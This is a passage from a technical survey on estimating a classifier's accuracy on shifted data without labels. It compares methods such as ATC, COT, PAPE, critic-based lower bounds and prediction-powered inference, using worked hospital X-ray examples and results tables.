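| Agreement | 20 | −0.64 | 0.51 | −0.53 |
| ATC | 19 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| COTT | 18 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.85 |
| COT | 7 | 0.80 | 0.19 | −0.79 |
| Nuclear norm | 7 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| DoC | 5 | −0.51 | 0.34 | −0.75 |
| MaNo | 4 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.47 |

(The agreement method here relies on a whole pool of models, unlike GDE, which needs only two.)

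Nearly every method did well on corrupted CIFAR images, which most earlier papers used for testing, but none was effective on iWildCam. Good calibration wasn't essential for the agreement method. Its correlation was higher on RxRx1 (0.98) than on ImageNet-Rendition (0.93), even though the models were much worse calibrated on RxRx1.

MaNo ranks low in Yu and colleagues' comparison but did better in Xie and colleagues' tests. Xie and colleagues scored one network on many shifted datasets, whereas Yu and colleagues scored many networks on one dataset. MaNo's scale may differ between architectures, which matters only when comparing different networks. Yu and colleagues describe their DoC as the difference in confidence, without the source accuracy. A strong model and a weak one that lose the same amount of confidence would therefore get the same score, so the low correlations are weak evidence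 about how well DoC estimates accuracy.

The worst results come from CheXpert, CelebA (photographs of faces) and Waterbirds (birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water). In each, the target is the group on which models usually do worst, such as waterbirds on land, and it contains a single class. COT fails on such targets because it assumes the classes occur in the same proportions as in the source. If 20% of source images show waterbirds, a model that confidently recognises every target image as a waterbird gets an estimated accuracy of about 20%, while a model that confidently mislabels 80% of them as landbirds gets an estimate near 100%. The better model therefore gets the lower estimate, which is consistent with COT's correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds.

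ATC doesn't use class frequencies, but its correlation on Waterbirds was only 0.22. Restricting the data to a single class doesn't fully explain this, because ATC's correlation within each class on PACS was between 0.74 and 0.88. Yu and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the spurious link between bird and background. In Garg and colleagues' simple model, ATC is exact when a spurious link changes, but only because high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct answers are equally common among the examples that don't fit the link. Yu and colleagues suggest that real networks often misclassify such examples with high confidence. For instance, a network that has learned to associate blond hair with women may confidently classify a blond man as not blond. If such mistakes outnumber the low-confidence correct answers, ATC will overestimate accuracy.

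## When the bias on new data can be known

Every estimator discussed so far fails on some kind of shift, and Garg and colleagues prove that no better design can remove this weakness entirely. Suppose the developers had unlimited data, so that they knew the distribution of inputs and labels at the source, p_s(x, y), and the distribution of inputs at the target, p_t(x). A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with these distributions. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if p_t(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, is identifiable. Average confidence (AC) on the target can be computed from the inputs alone, so the target residual is identifiable under the same condition.

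For the first half of the proof, if the developers know p_t(x) and p_t(y | x), they know the whole target distribution and can calculate any classifier's accuracy on it. For the other half, suppose the classes are 0 and 1, and two sets of label probabilities, P and Q, both fit everything known. Take a classifier that predicts 0 wherever P makes class 1 more likely than Q does, and predicts 1 wherever P makes it less likely. On all those inputs, the classifier is wrong more often if P is true than if Q is true. Its accuracy therefore depends on which is true, and the developers can't tell which from the data.

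The proof uses a classifier chosen so that its accuracy differs between P and Q, but another classifier may be equally accurate under both. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of one kind of image and 60% of another if P is true, and the reverse if Q is true. If the two kinds are equally common, its accuracy is 75% in both cases. But the developers would have to know that the two accuracies are equal, which is itself an assumption about the labels.

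### Two hospitals with the same X-rays

An invented example shows what this means for any correction. A classifier gives clear images a confidence of 0.9 and hazy ones 0.7. Hospitals A and B have the same mix of images, but B's radiologists apply stricter criteria to hazy images.

| | Confidence | Share at source | Accuracy at source | Share at A and B | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
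| Clear images | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Hazy images | 0.7 | 10% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 40% |

The classifier is calibrated at the source, where AC and accuracy are both 0.88. AC is 0.78 at both new hospitals. Accuracy is 0.78 at A and 0.60 at B, so the target residual is zero at A and 0.18 at B.

An estimator that uses source data and unlabelled target inputs has the same information at both hospitals, so it must give both the same estimate. Subtracting nothing makes the estimate correct at A but 18 points too high at B, while subtracting 0.18 makes it correct at B but 18 points too low at A. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.69, which is 9 points off at each. More unlabelled X-rays don't help, and neither does fitting on corrupted source images, because those images are the same for both hospitals.

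*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for corrections to a language model's confidence. Suppose that, at one confidence level, the share of correct answers could be 10 percentage points above or below some value, and the unlabelled prompts look the same either way. Then any correction has a squared error at least 0.01 above the best achievable in at least one of the two cases.

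### Covariate shift and label shift give different answers

Assuming that the shift is one of two familiar kinds isn't enough to determine the bias. Take the classifier from the first section, which catches 60% of sick patients and clears 95% of healthy ones. Suppose that an X-ray either shows a shadow or doesn't, and that the classifier reports pneumonia exactly when there is one. At the developers' hospital, 10% of patients are sick, so 10.5% of the images show a shadow. At the new hospital, 27% of the images do.

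**If this is label shift,** shadows are as common as before among the sick and among the healthy. The share of sick patients, q, then satisfies 0.60q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.27, so q is 40% and the classifier's accuracy is 81%.

**If this is covariate shift,** patients with a shadow are as likely to be sick at the new hospital as at the source, and so are patients without one. At the source, 57.1% of patients with a shadow were sick and 95.5% of those without one were healthy, so accuracy at the new hospital is 0.27 × 0.571 + 0.73 × 0.955, or about 85%.

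Both explanations fit the source data and the 27% perfectly, so a method that is right under one must be about four points off under the other.

Garg and colleagues make the same point with inputs that are single numbers. Each class follows its own bell curve, and the target mixes the two curves in new proportions. They state that the two kinds of shift imply different error rates for every classifier, but a sign error in their proof hides an exception. The two error rates are equal if the classes are equally common at the source and the classifier's cut-off is halfway between the curves. The error rates do differ for other classifiers, so the conclusion that no single method can work for both kinds of shift still holds.

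### Reweighting the source residual

If the developers are willing to assume covariate shift, they can calculate the target residual from source labels. Write c(x) for the confidence on input x. The target residual is the average gap between confidence and the chance of being right:

r(target) = Σ p_t(x) · [c(x) − P(correct | x)],

with the sum over all inputs. Under covariate shift, P(correct | x) is the same at the source. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_s(x) gives

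r(target) = Σ p_s(x) · w(x) · [c(x) − P(correct | x)], where w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x).

This is the average source residual with each input weighted by how much more common it is at the target.

The classifier described earlier has a confidence of 0.8 on two groups of X-rays, but it is right on 90% of one and 50% of the other, so the residuals are −0.1 and +0.3. The groups are mixed 75:25 at the source and 25:75 at the target, so the weights are 1/3 and 3. The weighted average of the residuals is 0.75 × 1/3 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.20. Subtracting it from the AC of 0.80 gives 0.60, which is the true accuracy at the target.

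The usual method, importance weighting, skips the residual and applies the same weights to the correctness of the source predictions. With exact weights and unlimited data, it also gives 0.60. When the weights are estimated, a good reason to prefer residual correction is that the residuals average zero under any weights if each confidence already equals the chance of being right. In that case, wrong weights don't bias the corrected estimate, but they can still bias plain importance weighting.

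In practice, the weights come from a second classifier, trained to tell target inputs from source inputs. If it gives an input a probability h of coming from the target, the weight is

w = (n_s / n_t) · h / (1 − h),

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of source and target inputs. With equal numbers, an h of 0.75 gives a weight of 3.

Uneven weights reduce the effective number of labels. By a standard approximation, n weighted labels give an estimate about as precise as (Σw)² / Σw² unweighted ones would. With the example's weights of 1/3 and 3, 1,000 labelled source images are equivalent to about 430 unweighted ones. If the group that makes up 75% of the target were only 1% of the source, its weight would be 75, and the 1,000 images would be equivalent to about 18.

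For label shift, the equivalent solution is to weight by class. In the shadow example, sick patients would get a weight of 4 and healthy ones 2/3. This works only if the classes look different enough. If shadows were equally common among the sick and the healthy, we couldn't estimate how many patients were sick from the share with shadows.

A weaker assumption covers some cases where inputs and labels both change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) introduces sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few input features may change together. The distribution of the remaining features, conditional on the label and those few features, must stay the same. The paper shows that this assumption, together with some further conditions, makes the target performance identifiable.

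### PAPE

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) use the same weights in a different way in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), recalibrates a two-class model for each target:

1. Estimate a weight for every labelled source input.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the label from the model's output, giving each source input its weight.
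3. Apply this regression to the model's outputs on the target.
4. Average the recalibrated confidences in the predicted classes.

In the two-group example, every image has a confidence of 0.8 and 60% of the predictions are correct after weighting, so PAPE also gives 0.60. As with AC, PAPE's error can't exceed its calibration error on the target.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. They trained five kinds of model on each state's 2015 data, used the 2016 data as labelled source data, and estimated performance on 36,557 batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. They also used eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark whose shifts may not be covariate shifts. The table gives the mean absolute errors of the accuracy estimates, in units of the standard error of an accuracy measured on 2,000 people.

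| Estimator | Census | TableShift |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 1.62 | 2.11 |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 2.10 | 2.80 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 1.58 | 1.94 |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | 1.13 | 1.74 |
| AC, calibrated on source | 1.08 | 1.79 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.59 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.52 |

An estimator that always gave the true accuracy of each period would still score about 0.8, because accuracy measured on 2,000 people is noisy. PAPE and calibrated AC both come close to that on the census data. For a model with 80% accuracy, one unit is about 0.9 percentage points, so the two differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The benefit of reweighting is clearer in the root mean squared error, which penalises large errors more. It is 1.28 for PAPE, 1.40 for importance weighting and 1.75 for calibrated AC. Reweighting therefore seems to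 matter mainly when AC's estimates are far off.

All the errors are larger on TableShift, though PAPE's is still the smallest. The estimators there were fitted using labelled data from the shifted populations, which a hospital with no labels wouldn't have.

Białek and colleagues also argue that PAPE is less noisy than importance weighting, at least when the shift is small. If every prediction has a calibrated confidence of 0.8, PAPE averages a constant, while importance weighting averages zeros and ones. But they treat the calibration as exact, which leaves out the noise from fitting it to the same zeros and ones.

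### Inputs that the source lacks

The weight w(x) divides by p_s(x), so it is undefined for an input that never occurs at the source. If 30% of the new hospital's images come from a type of scanner that the developers never used, the source labels give no information about those images unless the developers assume that the scanner makes no difference.

Overall accuracy can then be given only as a range. Suppose reweighting gives an accuracy of 0.90 on the familiar 70% of images. Accuracy on the rest could be anything from 0 to 1, so overall accuracy lies between 0.63 and 0.93. The width of the range always equals the share of unfamiliar inputs. The distance check in the previous section counts every unfamiliar input as wrong, so it in effect gives the lower end.

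*Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) simulates this problem. Each input has five coordinates, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the source data and between −0.5 and 0.5 in the target data. At a point outside the source region, an estimator that used the source data did no better than one that didn't.

The set-up also shows why images are difficult. The source covers half of the target's range on each coordinate, but a target input falls in the source region only if all five coordinates do, which happens for 1 in 32 target inputs. With 20 coordinates, it would happen for about one in a million. An image has many thousands of pixels, although hospital images vary in far fewer ways than that. Białek and colleagues worked only with tabular data and say that PAPE suits inputs with few dimensions.

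Experiments on reweighting often guarantee that the source and target overlap. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which proposes another way to compute the weights, splits each tabular dataset in two by the value of one feature. It then moves a random 10% of the second part into the source and uses the other 90% as the target. Every kind of target input therefore also occurs in the source. This condition favours reweighting, and data from a new hospital may not meet it.

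### The same shift from different causes

The inputs also can't show that a shift is a covariate shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, users become less active, which makes them more likely to cancel. In another, the software fails to match half of the users to their activity records and fills in zeros. Recorded activity falls in both scenarios, but in the second the users haven't changed.

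They compared importance weighting with a method based on optimal transport, unrelated to COT. The optimal transport method pairs new users with labelled earlier ones and keeps the earlier labels, on the assumption that only the recorded features have changed. The table gives the mean absolute error in the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
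|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true. When that assumption was false, or when the two causes were combined, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues get the missing information from outside the data. Software monitoring can reveal that the matching failed and for which users. The operators can then reproduce the fault in labelled data and measure its effect. The great advantage of this fitted correction over those in earlier sections is that the operators know the labelled shift has the same cause as the real one.

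### A limit on the accuracy gap

Rosenfeld and Garg settle for a lower limit on accuracy instead of an estimate. They start from the fact that a classifier's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the true labels. The accuracy gap is therefore

(disagreement with the truth on the target) − (disagreement with the truth on the source).

Computing this requires target labels, but a second classifier, called a critic, can stand in for the true labels. The method trains the critic to agree with the original classifier on source inputs and to disagree with it on target inputs. If the critic's disagreement with the original classifier increases from source to target by at least as much as the true labels' disagreement does, the critic's increase is an upper limit on the accuracy gap.

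Suppose the original classifier has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 38% of target inputs. The gap is then at most 35 points, so the target error is at most 45% and accuracy is at least 55%. The full bound also subtracts an allowance for sampling error,

√((n_s + 4n_t) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_s · n_t)),

where δ is the accepted probability that chance makes the bound fail. With 5,000 inputs from each distribution and a δ of 0.01, the allowance is 4.8 points and the limit falls to about 50%.

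The critic is a linear classifier that takes either the original network's internal features or its logits as input. On source inputs, it learns with the usual logistic loss to copy the network's predictions. On target inputs, the loss is

log₂(1 + exp(z_k − average of the other logits)),

where k is the class that the network predicts and z_k is the critic's logit for it. Lowering this loss pushes z_k below the average of the others, and then some other class must have a larger logit, so the critic disagrees. Rosenfeld and Garg train several critics and keep the one with the largest excess disagreement on held-out data.

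The assumption is that the true labels imply no larger drop in accuracy than the best critic does. The best critic is the simple alternative labelling that agrees with the network on the source and implies the largest drop. The assumption can hold even if the true labelling isn't linear. Rosenfeld and Garg find it plausible because true labels aren't chosen to defeat a particular classifier.

At hospitals A and B, the most damaging critic disagrees with the classifier on hazy images and agrees on clear ones. It disagrees on 10% of images at the source and 60% at the target, so the gap is at most 50 points. Subtracting this from the source accuracy of 88% gives a lower limit of 38% on target accuracy. The limit is correct at both hospitals, where accuracy is 78% and 60%, but it isn't very informative. It would be wrong at a third hospital that also judged clear images so differently that accuracy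 fell to 30%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on the 11 image benchmarks described earlier. The last two columns are for networks with domain-adversarial training, and the errors are in points.

| Version | Coverage | MAE | Coverage, adversarial | MAE, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 98.9% | 14.9 | 75.0% | 9.5 |
| Features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Logits, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 8.9 | 43.3% | 6.4 |

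With about 90 predictions, a coverage of 98.9% means a single failure, and that estimate was too high by only 0.1 points. However, the MAE is 14.9 points, compared with 10.9 for AC and 6.7 for ATC, and practically all of the error is underestimation. The trade-off is still good for someone who needs a safe figure, and better than subtracting a constant from AC, which lost about as much accuracy but reached a coverage of only 88%.

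The bound's success is partly due to the sampling allowance. Without it, about a quarter of the limits were too high, by 7.7 points on average. The allowance is large for small test sets, at least 18 points for the smallest, which has 68 images. It is meant to cover sampling noise, which may explain all of these errors. But if some had another cause, the bound would fail more often on large test sets, where the allowance almost disappears.

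Domain-adversarial training weakens the bound, as Rosenfeld and Garg predicted, because it makes source and target features hard to tell apart. A good critic can be used to tell them apart, by guessing "target" when it disagrees with the network and "source" otherwise. If source and target inputs are equally common and the excess disagreement is Δ, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. The training therefore tends to keep Δ small, even if the network makes many mistakes on the target. In the tests, a quarter of the limits from logits were too high for these networks, though by less than five points on average.

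### Measuring the residual with a few target labels

A hospital that can label even a small random sample of its X-rays can measure the target residual directly. The corrected estimate is

AC on all target inputs − average residual on the labelled target inputs.

Unfitted DoC is the same formula with the residual measured on the source. Here the labelled inputs come from the target, so we don't have to assume anything about the shift or the classifier's calibration. Averaged over random samples, the AC of the labelled inputs equals the AC of all inputs, so the two cancel and only the accuracy remains. The method is a form of prediction-powered inference. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to classifiers' accuracy, and survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

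Suppose a hospital has tens of thousands of unlabelled X-rays with an AC of 0.72, and radiologists label another 200 chosen at random. On those 200, AC is 0.73 and accuracy is 0.58, so the average residual is 0.15 and the corrected estimate is 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57. The labels alone would give 0.58, but the correction lowers this by one percentage point because the model's confidence suggests the labelled images are slightly easier than the rest.

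If the labelled and unlabelled samples are independent, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(residual) / n + Var(confidence) / N,

with n labelled and N unlabelled inputs. The second term is negligible when N is large. If single residuals have a standard deviation of 0.42, the standard error is 0.42/√200, or about 0.030. For the labels alone, it is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 200), or about 0.035. The correction is worth as much as 78 extra labels.

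Most of the benefit still comes from having labels rather than from the correction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average absolute error is about 0.8 standard errors. With 25 labels and the same spread of residuals, that is 6.7 points, which equals ATC's average error in Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison but without ATC's upward bias. Without the correction, about 35 labels would give the same average error.

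The labelled inputs must be a random sample of the target. If the radiologists label only images that a doctor found puzzling, the measured residual will probably be too large and the corrected estimate too low. Labels from last year's patients are also unrepresentative if the mix of patients has changed since.

Boyeau and colleagues tested the method with five ResNets on ImageNet's validation images, hiding most of the labels. The correction made the labelled sample as informative as one about 50% larger. This test involved no shift, and the gain may be smaller on shifted data. The gain depends on how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, and Su and colleagues found that this separation gets worse on new subtypes.

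### When labels alone do better

The correction increases the error if residuals vary more than correctness itself does. Since

Var(residual) = Var(correctness) + Var(confidence) − 2 · Cov(confidence, correctness),

this happens when the variance of the confidences is more than twice their covariance with correctness. Suppose the confidences at the hospital have a standard deviation of 0.2 but are unrelated to whether the predictions are right. The standard error is then 0.038, worse than the 0.035 from labels alone.

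Constant overconfidence doesn't affect the corrected estimate. Adding 0.1 to every confidence raises both AC and the average residual by 0.1, which cancels when the residual is subtracted, and leaves all the variances unchanged. A classifier's confidences can therefore help estimate its accuracy when labels are available, even if they are useless for this without labels.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports two cases in which its method needed more labels than an analysis using labels alone. In a study of deforestation, with a simple linear predictor in place of a good one, the method needed 40 labels to reach a conclusion that labels alone reached with 35. In a study of proteins with only 1,000 unlabelled examples, it needed 869 labels, compared with 652 for labels alone, because the second term of the variance formula, which depends on the amount of unlabelled data, was no longer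 negligible.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the confidences by a weight λ. The estimate becomes

accuracy on the labelled inputs + λ · (AC on all inputs − AC on the labelled inputs).

Setting λ = 1 gives the full correction, and setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from labels alone. With plenty of unlabelled data, the best λ is the covariance of confidence and correctness divided by the variance of confidence. In very large samples, PPI++ is never worse than using labels alone.

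*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can do worse than labels alone in small samples. It has to estimate the covariance between prediction and truth from the same few labels, and errors in that estimate add noise. For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats labels alone only if the correlation between prediction and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. For accuracy it is only a rule of thumb, because correctness is either 0 or 1.

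A more serious problem is that the usual formula always gives a narrower interval for PPI++ than for labels alone, even when PPI++ has the larger true error. When Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the truth only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting fixes this by estimating λ on half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. But with 20 labels, it needs a correlation of 0.35 instead of 0.24.

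### Correcting language models that judge other models

Researchers now use the same correction to evaluate language models. They use a language model as a judge in place of the classifier's confidence, and estimate the judge's bias from a small number of human judgements.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) estimates how often an older model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, wins on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. GPT-5.2 judged the same comparisons and agreed with the human choice 68.34% of the time.

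That is too little agreement for the full correction to help. Suppose both the people and the judge choose each side about half the time. The difference between a human verdict and the judge's verdict is 1 or −1 in 31.7% of comparisons and zero in the others, so its variance is about 0.32. The human verdicts alone have a variance of 0.25, so the full correction would make the estimate worse. The correlation between the two verdicts is about 0.37, so the best λ would reduce the variance by 13%, equivalent to about 16% more human verdicts. The paper's remedy is to train a classifier that predicts where the judge will agree with people, and to use those predictions to filter the judge's verdicts.

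The correction also has to allow for how the human verdicts were chosen. A ranking site may show people the pairs of models whose order is still uncertain, so the labelled comparisons aren't a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most earlier work assumes a fixed sampling scheme, and develops a version for when the choice of pairs depends on earlier results. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, use prediction-powered inference to choose a model's settings when most of the evaluations are automatic.

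Dey and colleagues use target labels to decide whether to replace a language model's confidence with a corrected version. They also have a probe, a small model that predicts whether an answer is right. Comparing the original and corrected confidence with the probe's predictions needs no labels, but a version copied from the probe would look perfect no matter how wrong the probe was. Prediction-powered inference removes this bias by measuring the probe's errors on labelled prompts.

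The rule for adopting a correction works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, grows whenever the corrected confidence is closer to the truth than the original on a labelled prompt, and shrinks whenever it is further away. With one candidate and an accepted error rate of 5%, the rule adopts the correction if the stake reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the correction doesn't help. In 47,400 simulated allocations of labelled prompts, the rule adopted a correction that did lower the error in 43% of cases, compared with 15% for a more conventional test.
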